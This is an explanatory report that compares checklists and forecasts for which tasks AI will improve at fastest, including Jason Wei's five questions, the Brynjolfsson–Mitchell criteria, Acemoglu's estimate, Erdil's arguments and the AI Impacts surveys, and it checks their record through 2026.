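# Heuristics for predicting which tasks AI will improve at fastest

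## Five questions for judging how fast AI will improve at a task

Heuristics for predicting AI progress are short checklists for guessing which tasks AI systems will improve at soonest. A task here is a piece of work with a recognisable start and a result that someone can judge, such as translating a letter or mending a leaking pipe. A job consists of many tasks. Researchers, investors and employers want these checklists because AI improves at some tasks sooner than others, and no accepted theory predicts the order.

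The best-known recent checklist comes from Jason Wei, a researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs who earlier helped create the o1 model and the Deep Research product at OpenAI. He presented it in a talk to the Stanford AI Club in autumn 2025. Kim (2025) posted the talk's abstract on 28 October in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. *Asymmetry of Verification*, a blog post by the venture capital firm Founder Collective, gives the list as five questions: Is the task digital? Do people find it easy? Can AI go beyond what people can do? Is there plenty of data? Is there a single objective metric?

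Other written summaries of the talk list fewer questions. Fighter's World, in *Rationally Understanding AI Capability Limits*, gives four, combining the question about volume with the one about human ease. It says that tasks that are easy for people are often easy for AI too, though AI can exceed human limits when there is a lot of material to analyse. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* lists three and treats the metric as an exception to the need for data, since a system with a clear measure of success can generate its own practice material. *AI in 2025* also lists three and omits the metric. Wei probably gave three main questions with two qualifications, which his listeners counted differently. All of these accounts are second-hand, so the content of the questions is more certain than their phrasing. The discrepancy still matters when scoring a task out of five, because if a metric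 can substitute for data, the task may need only one of the two.

### Jagged ability

Wei's questions are meant to make sense of what researchers call jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability across tasks that seem equally hard to people. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with helping to popularise it. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks, but *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes how poorly that guide works for AI. In 2025, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to arithmetic word problems, for instance that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average. A child who can do the sum can usually ignore such a detail, but every model the researchers tested did substantially worse than on the original problems.

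According to *AI in 2025*, Wei's example of jaggedness was that ChatGPT for a long time wrongly rated 9.11 as greater than 9.9. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, says in The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. On that view, a forecast for "AI" as a whole has little meaning, and each task needs its own forecast. Wei similarly used jaggedness to argue against a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superhuman at everything in one jump, and proposed that each task has its own rate of improvement.

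### How models learn

To understand much of the list, you need some idea of how a model learns. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training means adjusting those values, which developers do in three main ways.

One way is to use labelled examples. People pair each input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cow", and training adjusts the model until its answers match theirs. But the model may match them for a bad reason. Fighter's World gives the standard example, in which nearly all the photographs of cows show green fields, so the model can learn to respond to the green and then miss a cow on a beach. The examples therefore have to be numerous and cover the variety of the task.

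Language models begin instead with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in large bodies of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answers. Wei (2023), in *Some intuitions about large language models*, illustrates this with the fragment "Dartmouth students like to" and made-up probabilities for the next word, including 0.5 for "drink", 0.23 for "study" and 0.000004 for "aardvark". The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "drink", the penalty is 0.69; for "study" it is 1.47, and for "aardvark" 12.4. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous number of predictions. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and much else, and it learns most about the subjects that people have written about most.

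In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a check scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored higher. Wei explains in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that developers usually train the model on human examples first, until it succeeds some of the time, because a model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. After that, he argues, the model learns better from its own attempts, since its strengths differ from those of the people it copied. He gives mathematical word problems as a case where reward works better than copying solutions written by people. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, which are hard to get when each attempt is slow or nobody can say how good it was.

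### What each question means

The summaries describe each question in a phrase or two, which is too loose for a usable test because two careful raters could disagree.

A task is digital if the system's inputs and outputs are all data and it can try again without having changed anything outside the computer. The second condition reflects Wei's interest in speed of iteration, which he considers the reason progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Booking travel is a borderline case. It involves reading pages and filling in forms, but in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan broadly accepts that developers must test booking agents in real conditions before the agents meet the failures they need to learn from, and that customers may not want to be test subjects. Live booking therefore scores "partly", while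 booking on a practice copy of the website scores "yes".

Human ease is how little time, training or talent a task requires of people, and a task can require little of one but a lot of another. For example, a bilingual person can translate a paragraph in minutes, but someone who speaks only one of the languages would need years to learn how. Founder Collective counts translation as easy, and calls Tlingit easy "for a native speaker". In effect, it measures time for someone who already has the background. A rater can do the same if the background is ordinary among some group of people. A task that even trained people mostly fail at requires talent and scores "no".

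The question about exceeding human limits is about throughput, the total work that all running copies of a system can do in a given time. A task scores "yes" if machines could take on more items, or make more attempts at a single item, than any team of people could, and if the extra work would be worth having. Fighter's World mentions a borderline query from the talk, which asks how many couples married in Busan in 1983. One patient person with access to the right database could find out, so the task scores "yes" only if it is defined as answering queries like this for anyone who asks. Raters therefore have to agree on the scope of the task before they score it.

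Data is abundant if many recorded examples of the task done well exist in a form that developers can use. Text that describes the task is a weaker substitute. Bookkeeping is borderline, because companies have vast numbers of finished ledgers but keep them private. It scores "yes" for a developer with access to those ledgers, "no" for one without, and "partly" in a general forecast.

A single objective metric is one number that anyone would compute in the same way and that rises when the work gets better. Wei is interested in it because of his separate "verifier's rule", under which AI is easier to train on a task when the results are easier to check. The borderline case comes from his writing on tests for language models. Some chatbot rankings are based on people choosing the better of two answers. That produces a single number, but Wei points out that nobody can be sure how much of it reflects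 style and how much correctness. The number is therefore not fully objective, and it scores "partly".

### Level, rate and date of arrival

People who use a checklist like this one slide easily between three predictions. They may mean the level, which is how well AI does the task now. They may mean the rate, which is how much its performance rises in a year. Or they may mean the date of arrival, when AI matches a person of some stated skill. At a constant rate the three fit together in a simple sum:

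years remaining = (human level − present level) ÷ yearly gain

A forecaster who looks only at AI's current scores can misjudge which task it will match people on first. Suppose people score 100 on two tasks. AI scores 80 on the first and gains 2 points a year, so it will match people in ten years. It scores 5 on the second but gains 30 points a year, so it will match them in a little over three.

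Wei's questions concern how fast AI will improve at a task. Founder Collective introduces them that way, but its examples describe how well AI performs now, with translation between the top 50 languages "solved" and Tlingit "stuck". Comparing current performance shows where AI improved faster only if the tasks started from similar levels. Rates are also hard to measure near the top of a scale. Wei writes that language models got good at translation faster than researchers could develop good tests for it, so researchers stopped measuring. A task can have every advantage on the list and show no measured progress, because the progress is over or because nobody is measuring it. The five questions don't give dates, although Wei offered some in the same talk.

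### Four tasks scored

Tlingit is an indigenous language of Alaska and neighbouring parts of Canada with few remaining fluent speakers. Founder Collective scores Tlingit translation the same as translation between major languages, except that it has a shortage of data. The summaries list competition mathematics among AI's strengths and plumbing among the tasks that will be hard for AI, but they don't go through the questions for either. The table's scores for those two tasks therefore come from applying the tests above.

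| | Major-language translation | Tlingit translation | Competition mathematics | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easy for people | Yes, for a bilingual person | Yes, for a bilingual person | No: it takes rare talent | Partly: a trade to learn, but no rare talent |
| Beyond human volume | Yes | Yes | Yes: many attempts at each problem | No: one pipe, one repair |
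| Abundant data | Yes | No | Partly: many past problems with solutions, but far less than general text | No: manuals and videos, few records of the handwork itself |
| Single objective metric | Yes: closeness to a reference translation | Partly: few references to compare with | Yes: the answer key | Partly: a pressure test shows that a joint holds today |

One cell differs from Founder Collective's scoring. The post says Tlingit translation has a clear metric but also calls it unverifiable at scale, and these can't both be quite right. The usual automatic score compares a translation with a human one, so if few human translations exist, there is little to compute the score from. For translation, at least, the data and metric questions partly overlap.

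None of the summaries reports that Wei attached weights to the questions or rates of improvement to the answers. Without weights, the table can rank two tasks only when one scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Major-language translation ranks above Tlingit translation, which ranks above plumbing. Major-language translation also ranks narrowly above competition mathematics, but a stricter rater could mark translation down to "partly" on the metric because two good translations of a sentence can differ. The table could then no longer rank those two tasks.

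The list cannot settle whether AI will improve faster at competition mathematics or plumbing, even though this looks like the safest comparison of all, because plumbing scores higher on human ease. Mathematics against Tlingit is undecided for the same reason. Yet *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* puts mathematics ahead of both. That ranking requires an assumption that isn't in the list, that human difficulty counts for less than a good metric and a digital setting. Founder Collective makes this weighting explicit. It advises asking whether anyone can verify the result instead of whether the task is hard, and it thinks all of Wei's heuristics reduce to that test. This is a different and bolder theory than the list, which keeps human ease as a separate question.

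Without weights, the five questions can't rank most pairs of tasks whose answers differ. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 different sets of answers, which form 496 possible pairs. In 211 of those pairs, one task does at least as well as the other on every question. In the other 285, each task has an advantage the other lacks.

### What would count against the list

A rule of thumb can have exceptions, so one slow task with five good answers would not refute the list, but a pattern of wrong rankings would undermine it. To check for one, people who don't know how AI has since progressed could score many pairs of tasks that the list ranks. If the lower-scoring task improved at least as fast in about half of the pairs, the list would be no better than chance. The same method can test one question at a time, using tasks whose answers differ only on that question. The question about human ease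 is the obvious candidate for removal, because people readily overrule it for mathematics.

Raters would also have to score each task as it stood at the start of the period, because the answers to the five questions change. Wei notes that researchers can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases. Developers presumably do this most for the tasks they most want to improve. If a metric appears during a burst of progress, the same effort may have produced both, and counting the metric as a cause would make the questions look more predictive than they are.

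Another problem with the metric question is that a task without a metric has no measured rate of improvement. Wei observes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have had answers that were quick to check, and that benchmarks without such answers would struggle to catch on. Published scores therefore mostly cover tasks that pass his test, so they can't show that tasks failing it improve more slowly. To test that, people would need to judge work such as essays from successive models under the same conditions, year after year.

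Venture investment is done largely with documents and spreadsheets, and its result is a single number, the return. Read literally, Wei's questions suggest that AI could improve quickly here. But Founder Collective, a venture firm that admires Wei's list, expects AI to stay bad at such tasks for a long time, because the return takes ten years or more to arrive, which is too late to learn from. If that forecast holds up, the metric question needs an extra condition about how soon the number is available.

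## Earlier checklists and forecasts, and how they turned out

Wei presented his five questions in 2025, so there has been little time to check them against later progress in AI. Older rules of the same kind have a longer record. Most were meant to describe the AI of their day, but employers and students who read them want to know what AI will do in five or ten years, so the rules also serve as forecasts.

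### Written procedures and one-second tasks

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how susceptible different jobs were to computerisation. They argued that a computer can do only what a programmer has written procedures for, so computers would do best on problems that someone can specify, meaning that success can be quantified and easily evaluated. Erdil (2025) quotes their reasoning in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI.

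The claim about written procedures was out of date within a few years. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) explains why, using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. People recognise faces without being able to state the steps, so no programmer could write them down. Machine learning extracts the steps from examples instead, and by 2017 it had reduced error rates in some tests of image and speech recognition to roughly the human level.

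The claim about measurable success has held up much better, though for a reason Frey and Osborne did not give. In 2013 a programmer needed a clear specification to write the rules, whereas today a developer needs a clear measure of success to reward a model for good attempts. Erdil thinks specification still matters for this reason. In 2013, someone could have picked out competition mathematics as a promising task by asking only whether success was easy to evaluate, but they would have passed it over if they had asked whether a programmer could write out the method.

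Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and later led AI at the Chinese company Baidu, gave executives a simpler rule. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016), he wrote that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon after. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. The rule was based on training with labelled examples, the method Ng credited with almost all of AI's recent progress. He warned that it needed tens of thousands of pictures for a photo tagger, or tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for speech recognition.

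Taken literally, Ng's rule covers only quick tasks, but people also used it to mark a limit on what AI could do. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cite it as a reason to expect machine learning to do worse at games where the best move depends on distant events and knowledge of the world.

As a limit, one second proved far too low. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that in 2019 AI systems could complete only tasks that take people a few seconds, and that they can now finish 30-minute software tasks 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a similar measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% time horizon of an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview at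 16 hours or more, which is at least 57,600 times one second. METR considers its present tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

These are mostly software tasks, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Treating a long task as a series of one-second steps might also save Ng's rule, but would make it useless, since almost any mental task would then qualify.

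Ng's article included a table of what AI could do in 2016. Erdil points out that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Ng acknowledged that a breakthrough might make higher levels of intelligence possible, but he saw no clear path to one. The table described the products of 2016 fairly, but it was of little use for predicting what AI could do in 2025 because the important changes were in tasks that nobody would have thought to list.

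### Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's eight criteria

The most detailed early checklist is by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Their December 2017 article in *Science* gives eight criteria for telling which tasks suit machine learning. The list below keeps their order and gives a verdict on each criterion as of October 2026.

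1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as when a bank converts a loan application into a probability of default. Overturned. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A request to change a program can be vague, and many different changes may satisfy it.

2. Large digital data sets of input-output pairs exist, or people can create them. Held. Pretraining fits too, since each stretch of text and its next word make a pair. Where text is scarce, as in Founder Collective's example of Tlingit, models still struggle.

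3. The task gives clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics. Held. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rapid advances in mathematical reasoning, and says experts disagree about whether progress will carry over beyond mathematics and programming. Those are two fields in which software can check many of the answers.

4. The task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on diverse background knowledge or common sense. Overturned. Some of the software tasks that models now complete would take a skilled person more than a working day.

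5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision. Undecided. Chatbots now explain their answers on request. But as Erdil observes, language models do many tasks without anyone understanding their internal computations, so a user can't easily tell whether an explanation describes what really produced the answer.

6. The task tolerates error and doesn't call for provably correct or optimal solutions. Overturned. OpenAI (2026), in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released 722 manuscripts that one of its models had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument.

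7. What the system has to learn doesn't change quickly. Undecided. A model that can search the web doesn't need to have learned a fact to report it, and *3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* describes searches for public facts shrinking from hours to minutes or seconds. That helps with new facts but less with new skills.

8. The task requires no specialised dexterity, physical skill or mobility. Held, though on older evidence than the rest. Erdil wrote in March 2025 that robotics lacked good benchmarks and that existing systems would do very poorly on them if they existed. Later that year Wei still placed robotics, plumbing and hairdressing among the slow tasks.

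Three criteria held, three failed and two are undecided. Some of these verdicts are debatable, especially the one on the sixth criterion, tolerance for error. Mathematicians can use error-prone models because Lean catches the errors, but tolerance for error still matters in tasks with no such check. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also presented this criterion mainly as a constraint on adoption. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that language models will extend machine checking from proofs and code to ordinary documents. If he is right, the criterion will apply to fewer tasks, though language models are less reliable checkers than Lean.

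In 2017, the criteria on reasoning and dexterity each named something that people did well and machines did badly. The criterion on long reasoning no longer holds, while the one on dexterity has remained much more accurate. The article contains a good clue to why, in the exception Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made to the reasoning criterion for chess and Go. A computer can simulate those games quickly and perfectly, so it can play millions of them and label every position with the eventual result. They noted that most real-world domains have no perfect simulation.

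Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers turned out to be nearly as good for mathematics and programming. They can score an attempt at once, which makes reinforcement learning practical for long chains of reasoning. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly test. Pretraining probably also helped, by supplying much of the background knowledge that computers lacked according to the criterion. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the change.

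Physical work gained less from either development. A robot's attempt to repair a pipe takes real time and may damage the pipe. In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also attributed robots' clumsiness more to the state of mechanical manipulators than to machine learning, and better training methods alone can't improve the hardware.

Their article could have supported the opposite forecast about mathematics. In a passage on creative work, they say machine learning can search for solutions when someone has specified the desired properties and a simulator can evaluate each candidate. Their example is a heat exchanger that met its requirements for weight, strength and cooling better than any human design. Proving a theorem fails the reasoning criterion but passes the feedback criterion. The feedback criterion turned out to be the better predictor on the tasks that matter most for the comparison,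 but the 2017 list, like Wei's questions, offered no way to decide which criterion should count for more.

The earlier criteria that held, on data, feedback and physical skill, closely match Wei's questions about data, metrics and digital work. This supports Wei less than it seems to, because he drew up his list in 2025, when he could already see which of the older ideas had survived. Two earlier criteria resemble Wei's question about how easy a task is for humans, and both failed as limits on what AI could do. Ng's rule defines ease as a second of thought, and the reasoning criterion also favours tasks that need little thought.

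Brynjolfsson and Mitchell said that their list applied at least to "the currently dominant ML paradigm", by which they meant training on labelled examples, and that other approaches would probably suit other tasks. The list's failures therefore show that a checklist built around one training method can become outdated when the method changes, not that they misjudged the technology they were describing. A reader in 2017 had no way of telling when that change would happen.

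A longer version of the list, the rubric for Suitability for Machine Learning, scores tasks in more detail. It has 21 items in MIT IDE's *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), a summary by the authors' research centre. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* reports that researchers later used 23 criteria to score every task in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American occupations.

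The rubric distinguishes between tasks within a single job. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell concluded from it that machine learning could help lawyers sort documents for a case but would be much less able to interview witnesses or devise a winning strategy. They also considered some sales work a good fit, because transcripts of online chats record which answers led to a sale. The scores measure whether a task suits machine learning, which is closer to how well AI can do the task than to how quickly it will improve.

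### Tasks that are easy to learn

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a shorter rule in a forecast, dividing tasks into easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn. In an easy-to-learn task, the link between action and outcome is reliable, and an objective measure shows whether the action succeeded. A hard-to-learn task has no such measure, and the right decision depends on many details of the situation. "Easy" here means easy for a machine to learn, so competition mathematics counts as easy although very few people can do it.

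Erdil sets out the calculation behind the forecast. About 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. Only about 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6%. Acemoglu assumes that AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by about 30%, and labour makes up roughly half of their total cost, so the total saving is about 15%. A task that costs 85% of what it did is about 17.6% more productive:

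4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

Acemoglu's own figure, calculated from less rounded inputs, is about 0.7% over ten years. He argues that even this may be too high, because the early studies of AI's benefits covered easy-to-learn tasks and some of the later gains will have to come from hard ones. He lowers his estimate to less than 0.53% to allow for that.

The economic forecast covers the ten years to 2034, so it can't be judged yet. The split between tasks has held up well so far, because mathematics and programming, the clearest cases of rapid progress, both contain many tasks with an objective measure. But developers can move a task from one group to the other by writing new tests.

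Acemoglu's calculation also treats the set of exposed tasks as fixed. Erdil considers it a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", meaning cheaper and more polished language models. But he expects that within ten years AI will do many things that language models could not do at all when Acemoglu wrote.

### Extending a trend and reasoning from first principles

Erdil's objection to Acemoglu is part of a wider argument about how to forecast AI. One method is to measure what AI can do, see how quickly that has changed, and extend the trend. Another is to reason from first principles about how hard a task is, using the brain's computing power, the amount of training data available, and the difficulty of telling a system whether it succeeded. Erdil argues that extending trends often works better for tasks AI already does with minimal competence, and that first principles work much better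 for tasks it can't yet do or does very poorly.

Erdil's evidence is mostly a list of failed forecasts. Frey and Osborne assumed that future computers would need written procedures, as past ones had. Between 2012 and 2019, training on labelled examples dominated AI, and some economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. That description was too narrow once generative models arrived. Erdil thinks that people who now forecast the future of "generative AI" are repeating the mistake.

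For tasks AI can't yet do, he offers a worked example. The brain performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so 10<sup>24</sup> operations should be enough to train a system with human abilities if the learning algorithm is good enough. Developers passed that amount around 2023. What they lack is the algorithm. Evolution found one, and Erdil puts an upper limit of 10<sup>45</sup> operations on how much searching that could have taken. He estimates that people have spent between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations on AI so far, and expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in the remaining range, then, taking the higher starting point:

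chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 ≈ 3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The calculation is clear enough to dispute, but its result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed at most 10<sup>35</sup> operations, the same calculation would give 60%.

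Time horizons are a good test of how the part of the argument about trends has done since March 2025. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025), a lecture from August 2025, extended the trend to a full day's work, at 50% success, by early 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so the milestone arrived roughly a year early. The trend had steepened, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) plans on a doubling every four months, and treats the points before 2024 as unreliable because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks.

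This result supports Erdil's view that trends work for things AI already does, but it weakens the boundary he draws between those things and the ones that call for first principles. In 2019 AI could not do any of the day-long software tasks that it now completes half the time. Considered individually, those tasks would have called for first principles, even though they were further points on the same curve of task length. The failures on Erdil's list mostly came from assuming that future AI would resemble present AI. Extending a measured curve is different, and it can reach tasks that are still impossible when the forecast is made, but it requires a good scale, and nobody has an equivalent curve for plumbing.

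First-principles forecasts are harder to test because most of the dates they predict haven't arrived yet. Erdil cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computation and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Neither outcome would clearly refute Erdil's own forecast of a 10% chance by 2030. The method has a better record so far on the order in which AI becomes capable of different tasks. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to come before physical skills.

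People who reason in this way also disagree widely about dates. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Matthew Barnett, another researcher, thought perhaps one or two major hurdles remained, such as agency, while Erdil expected many more to appear as progress continued. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject extrapolation as a way to predict when remote work will be fully automated, because AI has automated so little of the economy that extrapolating gives an answer in centuries. They prefer to count the major abilities that AI still lacks, though there is no agreed list of these.

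### What researchers expected without a checklist

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers directly when they expect AI to manage particular tasks. It ran its first survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. Grace (2016) called for suggestions of concrete tasks from across the subfields of AI, some nearly within reach and some very hard. She preferred tasks close to existing research projects because researchers would find them easier to think about. Because the tasks were deliberately selected, the share that AI has achieved is a poor guide to work in general.

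*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. Of the researchers contacted, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if it chose not to.

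Half of the respondents estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The rest named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The date for a task is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents given fixed years put the chance at 50% after 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities put it at 50% after 17. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert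 surveys, along with the risk that optimists about AI are overrepresented. The order of the tasks should be more reliable than the dates, because Grace and colleagues asked about every task in both forms.

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave even odds that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024 and at high-school essays by 2026. Language models could write competent essays by 2023. Grace and colleagues kept all of the 2016 tasks in the later surveys whether or not AI had already achieved them, so the surveys provide no official scoring. The tasks, listed in their original wording in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), include writing readable code for simple algorithms and answering factual questions that a person could easily look up. Current chatbots routinely do both, though it is less certain that they beat an expert with a search engine on every such question.

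The table gives some of the dates from the 2023 survey. For the longer forecasts, it adds the stated number of years to 2023.

| Task | Even chance by | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 | Probably feasible |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2028 | Probably feasible |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 2035 | Undecided |
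| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Probably not feasible |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | 2042 | Not yet reliable |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | Close, perhaps achieved |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Claimed |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about mathematics. Respondents placed it last, after wiring a house, but it has come first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a startup's system that proved a conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, with the proof verified in Lean. Since September 2026, OpenAI has announced results on the Navier–Stokes equations and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both subjects of Millennium Prize problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it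 has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. AI Impacts' definition also requires a system to prove such theorems routinely and to choose them itself. Mathematicians may therefore take some time to agree that AI has met the definition, although the survey's forecast date was 19 years away.

Respondents made a similar judgement about jobs. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that AI could fully automate, they most often named one in the "Computer and Mathematical" category (91 answers). The next most common categories were science, healthcare, management and the arts, so the top five included no manual trades.

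Many respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how much talent and training people need to do them. In other words, they used Wei's question about human ease without his other four. Wei's full list doesn't rank mathematics against plumbing, but the researchers did in effect rank mathematics against a similar trade, and they seem to have got the order wrong. Having too many optimists among the respondents can't explain this error, because optimism would have made the dates for mathematics too early.

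The forecast dates barely moved in the year when ChatGPT became widely known. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave AI an even chance of reaching 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 98% on the test's hardest tier.

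One reason for caution is that forecasts of when a task will be "feasible" are hard to score, because feasibility depends on what a laboratory could have built. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public. Those forecasts are easier to check, but they depend on what laboratories choose to work on and announce as well as on technical difficulty.

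### Automating AI research by 2027

*AI in 2025* reports that Wei said in his Stanford talk that AI could automate AI research by 2027. It is the only summary of the talk to give this date, and it doesn't explain what Wei meant by "automate". He might have meant that AI would do most of the work under supervision, or that it could run a research programme with nobody involved.

His five questions have mixed answers for AI research. The work is digital, and many copies of a system can run experiments at once, but people don't find it easy. Finished papers are plentiful, but records of failed ideas and daily decisions are much scarcer. A program's speed can be measured with a single objective number, but no such number shows whether a research question was worth asking. His list therefore suggests that AI would improve faster at the engineering than at choosing research questions.

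The companies' own figures fit that division. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) says it has built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028, later than Wei's date.

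These companies have a commercial interest in appearing close to automating AI research, though some of their senior staff also consider the prospect dangerous. Clark reprints an open statement in which chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others, say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and ask the US government to support tools for pacing it. The statement is evidence of what insiders believe, but it includes no measurement of how close the companies are.

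Agents did less well in an independent test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents presumably could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed on the quality of the research, which the companies' figures on code and supervised work hardly measure.

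AI may improve most slowly at research that needs large experiments. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* would count it as a concrete milestone if an AI system proposed a new training method and showed that it worked at about 30 billion parameters. The participant expects such milestones to take longer because feedback arrives more slowly. A unit test takes seconds, but a training run of that size is slow and expensive, and faster reasoning doesn't shorten it much.

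Anthropic had reached Wei's milestone by May 2026 if "automate" means writing most of the code, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents had not reached it in July if it means producing, without human help, research that experts accept. The closest task in the AI Impacts survey, carrying out a study and writing a publishable paper, is forecast for 2042, fifteen years after Wei's date. Agents could already do the engineering in 2026, so Wei's date looks closer than the survey's, even if it turns out to be a few years early.

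## Why these properties should make learning faster

The older criteria that lasted concerned data, feedback and physical skill. The way models learn gives a reason for each of these and for the rest of Wei's list. Rough calculations are enough to show which properties could change learning speed by a factor of two and which by a factor of thousands.

### Digital tasks allow more attempts

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model on a digital task, and each attempt takes one minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the copies make:

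10,000 × 1,440 = 14.4 million attempts a day

A laboratory with 100 robots that need two minutes per attempt makes:

100 × 720 = 72,000 attempts a day

The developer gets 200 times as many attempts, because each one runs twice as fast and there are 100 times as many copies. Running another copy of a program takes computing time, while adding another robot takes parts, floor space and someone to look after it.

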